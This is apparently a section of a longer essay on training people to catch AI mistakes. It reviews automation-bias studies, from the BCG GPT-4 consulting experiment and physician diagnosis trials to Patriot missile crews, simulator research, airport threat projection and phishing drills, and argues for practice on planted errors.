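
### What was in the overview

That failure is harder to explain because, according to Candelon and colleagues, the overview included warnings as well as advice on prompting. The training lasted about 30 minutes and had three phases, which they call "tell, show, and do". Consultants heard about best practices for using GPT-4, saw them applied to a sample task, and then tried them out. Those about to do the Kleding case also heard about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems and saw an example of its reasoning going wrong. The trainers cautioned them not to rely on it heavily for tasks like this one.

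These consultants knew that GPT-4 could fail at the kind of task in front of them, and 40% of them still recommended the wrong brand. Similarly, the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study prescribed dangerous drugs despite a warning that the alerts could be wrong. A warning about a type of task doesn't identify which sentence in a fluent memo is false or explain how to find it.

The last phase came closest to oversight practice. Consultants used GPT-4 on a task they had just done without it, so each had their own answer to compare with the model's. That would have been a good time to ask them to look for a mistake and then show them whether they had found it. Candelon and colleagues describe the phase only as a chance for consultants to test what they had learned about using GPT-4, and mention no feedback on errors.

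The overview combined the warning with prompting advice, and no group received the warning without that advice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the warning helped a little while the rest of the training did harm, or whether the warning had no effect.

### Why the overview might have made things worse

Candelon and colleagues suggest that training may have made the consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. This is plausible, since someone who has just learned the right way to use a tool may expect it to work, but the researchers report no measure of confidence that would test it.

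The timings provide some indirect evidence. Compared with consultants without AI, those with GPT-4 alone finished the case 18% faster, and those who also had the overview finished 30% faster. The difference between the two AI groups is statistically significant, unlike the gap in correct answers. The trained group spent almost five minutes less on the case than the untrained one, although they had an hour and gained nothing by leaving early. Better prompts may account for some of the time saved, but some of it was probably time they would otherwise have spent on the interview notes, which contained the right answer.

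The overview didn't make people hurry in general, so it is too simple to say that training makes people careless. Among consultants using GPT-4, those who had the training took slightly longer on the shoe task than those who didn't, though that difference could be chance.

Another possible cause is that using GPT-4 well on most tasks involves leaving its work alone. On the shoe task, the more a consultant's final text departed from GPT-4's draft, the worse it tended to be. Candelon and colleagues put the loss at about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking for every 10% of divergence. The overview also led consultants on that task to keep more of GPT-4's text. Productivity training helps when it teaches people to leave good output alone, but the same habit is harmful when the output is wrong. No consultant did both tasks, so nobody in the experiment carried the habit from the shoe task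 to the Kleding case, but in an ordinary job the same person would do both kinds of work.

GPT-4's fluency also made its mistake harder to doubt. Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, one of the researchers, said participants told the team they hadn't checked the output "because it's so polished, it looks so right", according to GlobeSt's *When Generative AI Hurts Your Work Product* (2024). Many participants told Candelon and colleagues that they found GPT-4's reasons very convincing. But the model produced its recommendation first and the reasons afterwards, so the reasons were poor evidence that the recommendation was sound. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua told Somers in *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity* that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI.

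Graders scored the consultants' memos for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness without knowing which brand was correct. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those who had used GPT-4 scored about 1.5 points higher than those who had worked alone. The error is harder for a manager to catch than for the consultant, because the manager sees a well-argued recommendation and may never open the interview notes.

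The data don't show that the overview made people's wrong answers more persuasive. Among the wrong answers, memos from trained and untrained users of GPT-4 were about equally persuasive. The trained group wrote more persuasive memos only when they had chosen the right brand. Across all the memos, the difference between the AI groups is again significant only at the 10% level.

### How far the BCG result goes

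All the evidence against the overview comes from one task with one correct answer, and a different task might have shown a smaller or larger effect. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, which would probably solve the Kleding case from the original files. The exact percentages apply only to 2023, but the experiment is still relevant because people now give models harder work, some of which is beyond what current models can do.

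The experiment also covers only half of the signal detection table, because GPT-4's first answer to the Kleding case was wrong by design. Consultants lost nothing by ignoring it. Training them never to trust GPT-4 might have brought them back to about 84.5%, the rate for people without AI, and looked like a success. On the shoe task, the same advice would have lowered the quality of their work by more than a point out of 10. A better test would give each person several cases, with GPT-4 right on some and wrong on others, and count both the errors they caught and the good answers they rejected.

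Somers reports that Dell'Acqua and Katherine Kellogg, another of the researchers, still recommended training, in the form of an onboarding phase in which workers learn where AI does well and badly and get feedback on their performance. The half-hour overview had told consultants something about where GPT-4 fails, but feedback would also have shown them whether they could recognise a failure when it happened.

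### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The BCG overview lasted only half an hour and was mainly about prompting, so a longer course with more on checking might do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

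Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians had access to the model's unmodified recommendations, which served as the error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them. The cases came in random order so that physicians couldn't detect a pattern.

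Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Planted errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

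These averages understate the effect on the flawed cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the 14-point overall difference came entirely from the other three, where the gap would have been about 28 points. Only about 70% of physicians in either group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. If the errors harmed only those physicians, they lowered their scores by roughly 40 points on each flawed case.

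Planted errors still misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, including some on critical evaluation. This matters because hospitals may treat a certificate from such a course as a safeguard. But the trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Without the course, the errors might have lowered scores by 25 points instead of 14, or by only 10.

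To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice. If the course taught calibrated reliance, the trained physicians would do better when the advice was wrong and at least as well when it was right. If it only made them suspicious, they would still do better when the advice was wrong, but they would do worse when it was right.

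### Whether this was automation bias

The trial also had no group without AI advice, which makes its title open to dispute. Automation bias is a failure to check, but the trial measured the gap between doctors who had good advice for all six cases and doctors who had bad advice for three. That gap includes both the harm from the bad advice and the loss of the help that good advice would have given in those three cases.

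A companion trial suggests that the missing help could be substantial. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* randomly assigned 60 physicians in Pakistan with training in AI to work with or without a language model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% per case and those without it scored 42.6%. After adjustment, access to the model raised scores by 27.5 points, and it did not significantly change the time physicians took.

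Subtracting 28 points from the 84.9% that physicians scored with error-free advice gives a rough score of 57% on the cases with planted errors, still well above the 42.6% that physicians without AI scored in the companion trial. The comparison is loose because the two trials had different physicians and the cases may have differed in difficulty. But the flawed advice, which was presumably right about much else in each case, may have left physicians no worse off than having no advice.

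A physician who read the recommendation carefully, looked up the condition, and still missed a subtle error would get the same score as one who copied the answer without checking. The first needs more medical knowledge or a better method, while the second needs to start checking. To call the effect automation bias with confidence, researchers would need a record of what the physicians looked at before they answered.

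I would not take this as far as saying that the trial found nothing.

The share of physicians who named the correct leading diagnosis fell by 14 percentage points before adjustment, even though they were free to ignore ChatGPT and should have been able to identify its errors. Even if the drop happened because physicians lost useful help from ChatGPT, a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off.

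In the companion trial, the language model working alone outscored the physicians using it by 11.5 points, so they must have rejected, overlooked or failed to ask for a good deal of correct advice. Together, the two trials suggest that trained physicians relied on AI too little when it was right and too much when it was wrong. A course that made them more suspicious of AI in general would reduce their over-reliance but worsen their under-reliance.

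Both groups in the companion trial had received AI education, so the results don't support the abstract's conclusion that they underscore a "critical need for AI education". The trial shows how much trained physicians gain from access to a model, and untrained ones might have gained just as much.

### What training left undone

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether a change to the display could help physicians who had already had AI training. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averaged across three language models from different families.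 Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Unlike a general course, the cues gave physicians a hint about the particular answer in front of them. But the physicians may have learned to follow the traffic light rather than to find errors themselves, in which case they would miss any error that the three rating models also missed.

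### AI literacy and overconfidence

If people knew when they were doing badly with AI, they could slow down and check. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) had 246 people answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help, then estimate how many they had got right. Participants scored about 3 points higher than a reference population that had taken the test without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately. A second study, with 452 people, found the same pattern.

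This fits the suggestion that training made the BCG consultants overconfident, but it is only a correlation, because nobody assigned some participants to learn about AI and others not to. Confident people may be more likely to take up new technology and so to learn about it. Fernandes and colleagues also measured literacy with a questionnaire in which participants rated their own knowledge and skills. People who overrate themselves in general will report high AI literacy and overestimate their test scores, even if they have never taken a course.

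Self-assessment also differs from error detection, because a person can overestimate their total score and still be good at telling which individual answers look doubtful. Neither study measured self-assessment before and after a course and included a comparison group that didn't take it, so neither can show whether teaching AI literacy causes overconfidence. Whether months of using AI, rather than learning about it, weakens people's ability to check its answers is a separate question with its own evidence.

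### Patriot missile crews

The military faced the difference between operating a system and supervising it long before chatbots. The US Army's Patriot air defence system can detect, classify and engage targets largely by itself, while its crew monitors it and can intervene. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system misclassified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the crew did not stop the engagement in time.

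John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied these incidents for the Army and described them in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In his account, automation had turned the crews from operators into supervisors, but they still mainly practised set routines for running the equipment. They got much less preparation for judging whether the system's assessment of a situation was correct, which was the main thing the Army now needed from them. A crew could therefore be proficient by the Army's standards and still be badly prepared to overrule the system.

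The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had also taught crews to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks the Army had planned for, in which a crew that stopped to question each classification might respond too late. But in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. In terms of signal detection theory, the crews had learned a criterion for one setting and then worked in another, where the same level of trust was far more dangerous.

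The comparison with office work has limits. Patriot crews had very little time to decide, whereas the BCG consultants had an hour and left early. The shootings also had technical causes, including problems with identifying friendly aircraft, and a few accidents aren't enough to show how often better training would have prevented them. Still, a course whose final exercise is to write a good prompt has a similar gap to the one Hawley found in the Army's training. Hawley recommended that the Army reconsider how much of the job it had automated and demand more expertise from the people supervising the automation.

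## Practising on planted errors

The Patriot crews had much more practice running the system than doubting it. Trainees can practise doubt by reviewing output that contains planted errors and then finding out which ones they missed.

### How the exercise works

Suppose a hospital wants to train clinicians who review AI-written replies to patients. The instructor first chooses which kinds of error to plant. The best ones are mistakes that the system really makes and that could hurt someone, such as a wrong dose or a reply that overlooks a worrying symptom. The patient's chart has to contain something that exposes each mistake, because trainees can't learn to find an error that checking wouldn't reveal.

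The instructor then mixes the flawed drafts with good ones at a set rate, perhaps 4 in every 20. Trainees review the whole set with their usual tools and roughly their usual time per draft. They know that some drafts may be wrong, but not which ones or how many.

Afterwards the instructor goes through the errors the trainees missed and the good drafts they rejected, and shows them the line in the chart that would have settled each case. Trainees need to see both kinds of mistake, since someone who hears only about missed errors can miss fewer by rejecting more drafts. The trainees then repeat the exercise with new drafts, because they would remember the old ones.

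Ordinary work rarely provides this kind of feedback, because a clinician who approves a draft with a wrong dose may never hear about it.

### Missed alarms on a simulated spacecraft

The clearest comparison between practising on errors and being warned about them comes from a small experiment in Berlin. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system normally ran by itself, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke.

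An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, then named the fault and listed the steps for fixing it. The students could check both the alarm and the diagnosis against the raw data, such as tank levels and gas flows. They had to click on each reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers had a record of who checked what. The students also had two small side tasks to keep them busy.

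On the first day, students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand, without the aid. On the second day, they learned to work with the aid, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it.

They then practised for three 20-minute units, during which ten faults occurred. The aid caught all ten for half of the students but missed two for the other half. The researchers had this second group write down every fault they noticed and told them after each unit how well they had done.

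The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. One student ignored the instructions, so the analysis covers 23 students.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
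| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The difference at the first missed alarm is very large and unlikely to be due to chance, despite the small groups (p < 0.01). Both groups had received the same warning and the same four hours of manual training. The students who had practised on missed alarms also checked about a third more readings during quiet periods, and noticing a fault without an alarm requires checking the readings.

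The exact percentages are less reliable because they can't come from a full group of 12 students. The figures of 80% and 22.2% look like 8 of 10 and 2 of 9, so the counts seem to omit a few of the students who only got the warning.

By the second missed alarm, the warned students had caught up, probably because the first had taught them what the others had learned in training. If so, practice let people have their first failure in a training session, where it did no harm, but didn't give them an ability they would otherwise have lacked. That is still a good reason to train people, particularly for work in which the first failure could kill someone. Training may matter even more for people who review text, because a spacecraft's oxygen level visibly drifts out of range after a missed fault, but a reviewer who misses a false sentence may get no sign of it.

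The wrong diagnosis at the end fooled 17 of the 23 students, split almost equally between the two groups. Practice on missed alarms had taught students to watch for faults the aid didn't report, but they were no more likely than the other group to question its explanation of a fault it did report. The two groups had also checked diagnoses equally thoroughly during the first nine faults, looking at about 60% of the relevant readings.

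Individual habits made more difference. Students who later caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had been checking 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who accepted it. But about one in five of those who accepted it had looked at all the evidence they needed to catch the error.

### Practice on wrong diagnoses

The same laboratory had already run the reverse experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise. During practice, the aid gave some trainees false diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might fail. In the later test, the trainees who had received false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but they did not check the readings more often when the aid reported no problem.

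Each kind of practice therefore improved only the matching kind of checking. The students seem to have judged the aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately, and to have lost trust only in the one they had seen fail. This is sensible in a way, since a device can be bad at one job and good at another, but it means that a course has to include every kind of failure its trainees are supposed to catch.

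I am less confident in this conclusion than in the finding that practice works better than a warning, because it depends partly on finding no difference between groups of only 11 or 12 students. With groups that small, practice on missed alarms could have cut the share who followed a wrong diagnosis by 30 percentage points without producing a significant result. The two experiments are more convincing together because their results mirror each other.

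A larger study tested how much people learn from a single false diagnosis. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students on a newer version of the simulator and warned them all to cross-check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid was then right 5 or 20 times in a row, depending on the group, before it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end.

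| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Fooled, with no earlier failure | Fooled, after one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 20.4% | 4.5% |

One earlier failure cut commission errors by about three quarters. Only 11 students made the error, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 29 percentage points.

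The failure's effect on checking lasted for the whole session, which was two hours for the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses. Students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, against 92.0% for those who had not. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking just as thoroughly while it recovered. People can apparently regain their trust in a system and keep checking it, which suggests that planted errors need not put people off a useful tool.

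It is less clear whether they also keep the protection. After 20 correct diagnoses, the wrong one fooled three students who had not experienced an earlier failure and two who had. The benefit may have mostly worn off, or the difference may mean nothing, because one student more or less would change the comparison.

### Looking without seeing

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports the 88-student study again, along with another experiment in which 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a supervisor could not reasonably have asked more of them.

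Students who caught the error slowed down sharply when a reading contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer on contradictory readings than on normal ones. The students who missed it were apparently still performing the checks but had stopped taking in what they saw.

In the 88-student study, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the final diagnosis and asked students what they had just looked at. Five of the 11 students who had followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had seen, and three of them said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it.

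An instructor who uses planted errors should therefore not assume that a trainee who opened the chart also checked it. When a trainee misses an error, asking what the chart showed helps, because a trainee who never opened it needs a different lesson from one who read the right line without registering it. Requiring trainees to write down the chart's value before they approve a draft might help those who read without registering, but the Berlin experiments didn't test that.

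### Can training prevent automation bias?

These results are hard to reconcile with the conclusion of *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Dietrich Manzey co-wrote both that review and the papers on the Berlin experiments, so he knew about the experiments.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "prevented". No kind of training in these studies eliminated automation bias, and two of the 11 students who had practised on missed alarms still failed to notice the next one. The Berlin results support the claim if it means only that some errors will always remain. But readers could easily and wrongly take it to mean that training is useless.

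In some of the best-known studies, the training consisted of telling people something. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 144 students worked on a simulated flight task, alone or in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to events, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. All of the students knew that their gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

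The researchers gave each student one of three briefings. They told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second group that they had to. They also required the third group to check, but first explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and taught them what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
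|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the first briefing. Ordering people to check made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions or giving the student a partner. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later reported the same pattern in an aviation psychology journal.

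So a briefing can reduce automation bias, at least among students and for commission errors. Perhaps it didn't help with omissions because a wrong instruction can remind people of the briefing, but when the aid gives no instruction, they have to remember to look without a prompt. In Berlin, practice on missed alarms did get people to look during quiet periods, which no briefing in Skitka's experiment achieved.

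In *Aircrews and automation bias* (2001), Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with professional pilots, who flew a simulator in two-person crews. Neither training about automation bias nor prompts to verify had a detectable effect on the pilots' errors. This is the strongest evidence for the pessimistic view, because pilots, unlike students, supervise automation for a living. They may have heard warnings about automation many times before, though, in which case one more would add little.

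But the pilots' training explained the errors to them, whereas in the Berlin method people work with an aid, experience its failures, and get feedback on what they missed. The study is good evidence against relying on a briefing, but we can't conclude much from it about practice with planted errors.

I think practice can substantially reduce automation bias for the kind of failure people practise on, and that a briefing helps a little at best. But the evidence for practice is thin, because it comes from one laboratory, one simulator and fewer than 150 engineering students, whom the researchers tested on the same day as the training. A trial of the Berlin method with working pilots or doctors would be more useful than another experiment with students.

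### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airport security has used planted errors for much longer than AI training has. At several airports, software called Threat Image Projection adds pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' ordinary bags while screeners work. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar operators and industrial inspectors more efficient.

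Projection counters the low-prevalence effect by showing screeners threats more often. Because screeners can't tell whether a given bag is a test, they also have a reason to treat every bag as real. A classroom exercise can't do this, since trainees know it is an exercise.

Screeners also do computer-based training away from the checkpoint, using large sets of images that get harder as the screeners improve. A gun is easy to recognise from the side but may look like a short bar from the end, and objects are harder to spot in a crowded bag. Schwaninger and Hofer (2004) found large increases in detection after training that adapted to each screener. A study of 97 airport screeners reached the conclusion in its title, *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*. CASRA (2021), a Swiss institute that develops tests for screeners,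 writes that several studies have consistently found computer-based training essential for achieving and maintaining good detection performance.

These gains probably differ in kind from the improvement in Berlin. The engineering students already knew what a fault looked like, and practice got them to look for it. New screeners mostly don't know what a homemade bomb looks like on an X-ray, so looking harder wouldn't help them find one. They learn to recognise its parts, which CASRA lists as a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, connected by wires.

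People who oversee AI may need to practise both checking its output and telling good output from bad. A lawyer who knows that models invent court cases, and knows how to look one up, mainly needs to make a habit of checking. A new employee who doesn't know what a plausible sales forecast looks like first needs to see many good and bad ones.

Screening researchers also consider whether training only makes people more suspicious. Hofer and Schwaninger therefore advise against judging screeners by hit rate alone, both in training and in Threat Image Projection. They recommend using d′ and a similar measure, A′, because their data didn't quite fit the bell curves that d′ is based on. Schwaninger and Hofer used signal detection theory to measure the effects of training, so their result is better evidence of real skill than a higher hit rate would be.

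The Berlin experiments are weaker on this point because they report how often students missed the aid's failures, but not how often students suspected a failure when the aid was right. Still, the trained students probably had not simply become more suspicious, because they also checked more readings. In the simulator, those readings showed whether the aid was right. But a reviewer who does more checking of AI-written text will sometimes find two sources that disagree, and then has to decide which one to believe.

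Most of these studies come from the psychologist Adrian Schwaninger and researchers connected to him, and they measure performance on test images. Real bombs are too rare to calculate how many of them screeners catch. I still think these studies are the best evidence that regular practice on planted targets can build a skill in people who use it at work.

### Phishing drills at a hospital

The most sobering evidence comes from phishing drills, in which an employer sends its staff fake scam emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. The design has all the parts of a planted-error exercise: a realistic error appears during ordinary work, the employee makes a decision, and feedback follows at once.

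Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight months of phishing drills at UC San Diego Health, with more than 19,500 employees and ten emails. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of five groups. Four groups got a lesson when they clicked, and the fifth saw only an ordinary error page. Each group's lesson was either a page of tips or a set of interactive questions, and was either general or about the email that had just fooled the person.

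The average click rate in the four training groups was 1.7 percentage points lower than among employees who got no lesson, or about one fewer click for every 60 emails. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of employees fell for a request to update their Outlook password, but 31% fell for a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

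The effect was small partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons. In Berlin, by contrast, students spent an hour practising with the aid and discussed their results with a researcher.

Another reason is that only people who clicked got a lesson. About 9,000 of the roughly 15,800 employees in the training groups saw one, many of them only late in the study. The 1.7 points are an average over everyone, so the effect on people who got a lesson was probably larger. But the average is the right number for an employer deciding whether to pay for the drills.

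Ho and colleagues found one hopeful sign. Among employees given interactive lessons, those who had completed one were 19% less likely to fall for a later email than those who hadn't. Careful people may be more likely to finish lessons and to avoid suspicious links. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who completed a page of tips did no better afterwards. I'm not convinced. Finishing the interactive lesson meant answering every question, while finishing the page of tips took little more than a click at the bottom, so completing the interactive lesson may just have been a better sign that someone was careful.

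Drills like these also can't show whether people are good at spotting fakes or just suspicious of everything. The hospital recorded who clicked on fake emails but not who ignored genuine ones. An employee who stopped opening links altogether would have had a perfect record but missed the real change to the vacation policy.

Other large trials have been no more encouraging. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 employees, in which those who got lessons fell for more phishing emails than those who didn't. In a smaller follow-up, lessons helped a little, but so did emails that merely warned of consequences for failing future drills. The lessons may have worked mostly as a reminder that phishing exists. A reminder can't explain the Berlin result, because both groups there were told, just before using the aid, that it could fail.

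I don't think the phishing trials refute the case for planted errors, but they do show that a good method may lose most of its effect when an organisation runs it on thousands of busy people who never asked for it. An AI course that shows employees a pop-up after each missed error would be much closer to the hospital's drills than to the Berlin experiment.

### How long the benefit lasts

The Berlin studies did not retest participants a month later, so they show only that the habit of checking can last for an afternoon. In the studies of security training that Ho and colleagues review, people do better on security quizzes right after a course, but the improvement is gone after four or five months, and in one study after a month.

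UC San Diego Health also had its employees take a general security course every year, each at a different time. Those who had just completed it fell for the fake emails about as often as those who had taken it many months before, so the benefit either faded within weeks or was never large.

An annual exercise is therefore probably too rare. Airports instead plant threats all year round, and CASRA also takes the view that screeners need training to maintain their performance. A short monthly exercise seems a reasonable guess for AI overseers, but no study has compared different intervals.

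### How many errors to plant

Practice sets need enough errors for people to learn from, but a high error rate can teach them to be too suspicious. Suppose again that missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a good output. Reviewer B from the earlier examples, who has a d′ of 1.88, practises on a set in which 20% of outputs are wrong, as in the Berlin training, and learns the best criterion for that set. B then returns to a job in which only 1% of outputs are wrong.

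| B's criterion | Errors caught (of 10) | Good outputs rejected (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the practice set (20% wrong) | 9 | 322 |
| Best for the job (1% wrong) | 4 | 15 |

If B keeps the criterion from practice, then in every 1,000 outputs B catches about five more errors but rejects about 300 more good outputs. B's employer would correctly conclude that the training had made things worse. Real reviewers would probably adjust after a while, but they might do so by deciding the training had been unrealistic.

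One way around this is to start with many errors, so that trainees see plenty of examples, and then reduce the rate until it is close to that of the real job. The instructor can also tell trainees how the error rate in training differs from the rate on the job. There is little direct evidence for either measure, but both follow from the definition of the criterion.

The right rate of planted errors also depends on the purpose of the exercise. Trainees may need dozens of examples to learn to recognise a type of error but very few to keep up the habit of checking, since a single wrong diagnosis kept the Berlin students checking for two hours.

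Planting errors in live work, as airports do, would avoid the gap between practice and the job, but it is riskier with text than with luggage. When a screener misses a gun image projected onto an X-ray, the bag that goes through is harmless. A dosing error planted in a draft would reach the patient if the clinician missed it, so the software would have to stop every flawed draft before it went out and replace it with a correct one. A hospital that couldn't guarantee this should keep planted errors in a separate training set.

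### Exercises with language models

Researchers who plant errors in language models' answers mostly do so to test people. They much more rarely use the errors to train people and then measure whether the training worked. Some medical schools have begun to build exercises that come close to this.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried out such an exercise with 185 second-year medical students. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked on a case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after they had access to the chatbot, and rated how much it had influenced them.

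The chatbot helped on the whole, especially students who had done badly on their own. Accuracy improved for 65 students, got worse for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse reported more influence from the chatbot than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether their accuracy had improved as a result.

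This is useful for teaching because each of the 26 students has a record of giving up a better answer, which is more persuasive than a slide about automation bias. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such cases with a teacher-led discussion, which could serve the same purpose as the feedback in Berlin. But they describe a single round with one case, which can't show whether students would do better on the next one.

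Their exercise also differs from the Berlin method in that the researchers describe a working chatbot with no errors planted in its answers. The teacher therefore can't control which students see a mistake. If the chatbot gives most students good advice, as it seems to have done here, they mainly learn that following it works. Planting a wrong suggestion in some of the cases would give every student an error to find, and the first ranking would show whether they had a better answer before they saw the suggestion.

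The cases from the trial with physicians in Pakistan would suit such an exercise. The physicians' course could have included them, with a teacher going through each missed error before moving on to a new set of cases.

Choosing which errors to plant is harder with a language model than it was in the Berlin experiment. The spacecraft's aid could fail in two ways, by reporting nothing or by naming the wrong fault, and an hour of practice could have covered both. A chatbot can invent a source, leave out an allergy, get a sum wrong, or report that it ran a test when it didn't. If practice helps mainly with the kinds of failure people have experienced, a doctor who has learned to spot invented references may be no better at noticing an omitted allergy.

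## Teaching where a model tends to fail

Reviewers can't practise on every mistake a chatbot might make, but they can learn which kinds of case it tends to get wrong and spend their time on those. Several graders in the workshops wanted to work this way, but they would first have had to find the model's weak spots themselves. A list of weak spots is also more specific than the warning the BCG consultants received, which covered a whole type of task.

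In signal detection theory, knowing where a model tends to fail lets reviewers use a different criterion for each kind of case. They can reject answers on weak evidence where the model often fails, and require stronger evidence where it rarely does. They then catch more errors for the same number of false alarms, even if they are no better at recognising a mistake when they read it.

### Error boundaries

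Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong. A person's mental model of the boundary is their idea of where it lies. Suppose a hospital's software makes mistakes about young patients with low blood pressure, but a doctor believes it makes mistakes about all young patients. The doctor will check the cases where the software is likely to be wrong, along with many that don't need checking.

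People can learn a simple pattern in an AI's errors from experience. Bansal and colleagues had people play an online game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or not. Accepting Marvin's label earned a player 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could also ask for the correct label, which earned nothing. They couldn't judge the objects themselves, so they could only make money by learning which ones Marvin got wrong. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and only later realised that colour didn't matter.

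Players did better when one rule covered all of Marvin's mistakes than when two were needed, and better when the rule had no exceptions than when it had some. These results probably overstate how well people learn, because the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove those who weren't trying. Players also found out after every object whether they had been right, which overseers seldom do.

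### Teaching the boundary in advance

Trial and error is a bad way to learn when the errors are wrong diagnoses, so researchers have tried to teach people where a model tends to fail before they start work. They call this onboarding.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tested this kind of teaching on 150 crowd workers who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. Workers could answer a question themselves or press a button to submit the AI's answer. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

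One group of 50 first worked through nine examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, compared two similar questions, and wrote a rule about when to trust the AI. A second group got no teaching but, unlike the first, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. A third group learned from examples chosen by a different method.

The workers who were taught scored 58.2 out of 100 and those who weren't scored 57.6, so teaching made no real difference overall. Only 25 of the 50 taught workers wrote accurate rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were much too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the AI was good at questions about musicians. The 25 with accurate rules scored 62.8 and the other taught workers scored 53.5, though people who grasped the rules may also have been better at the questions.

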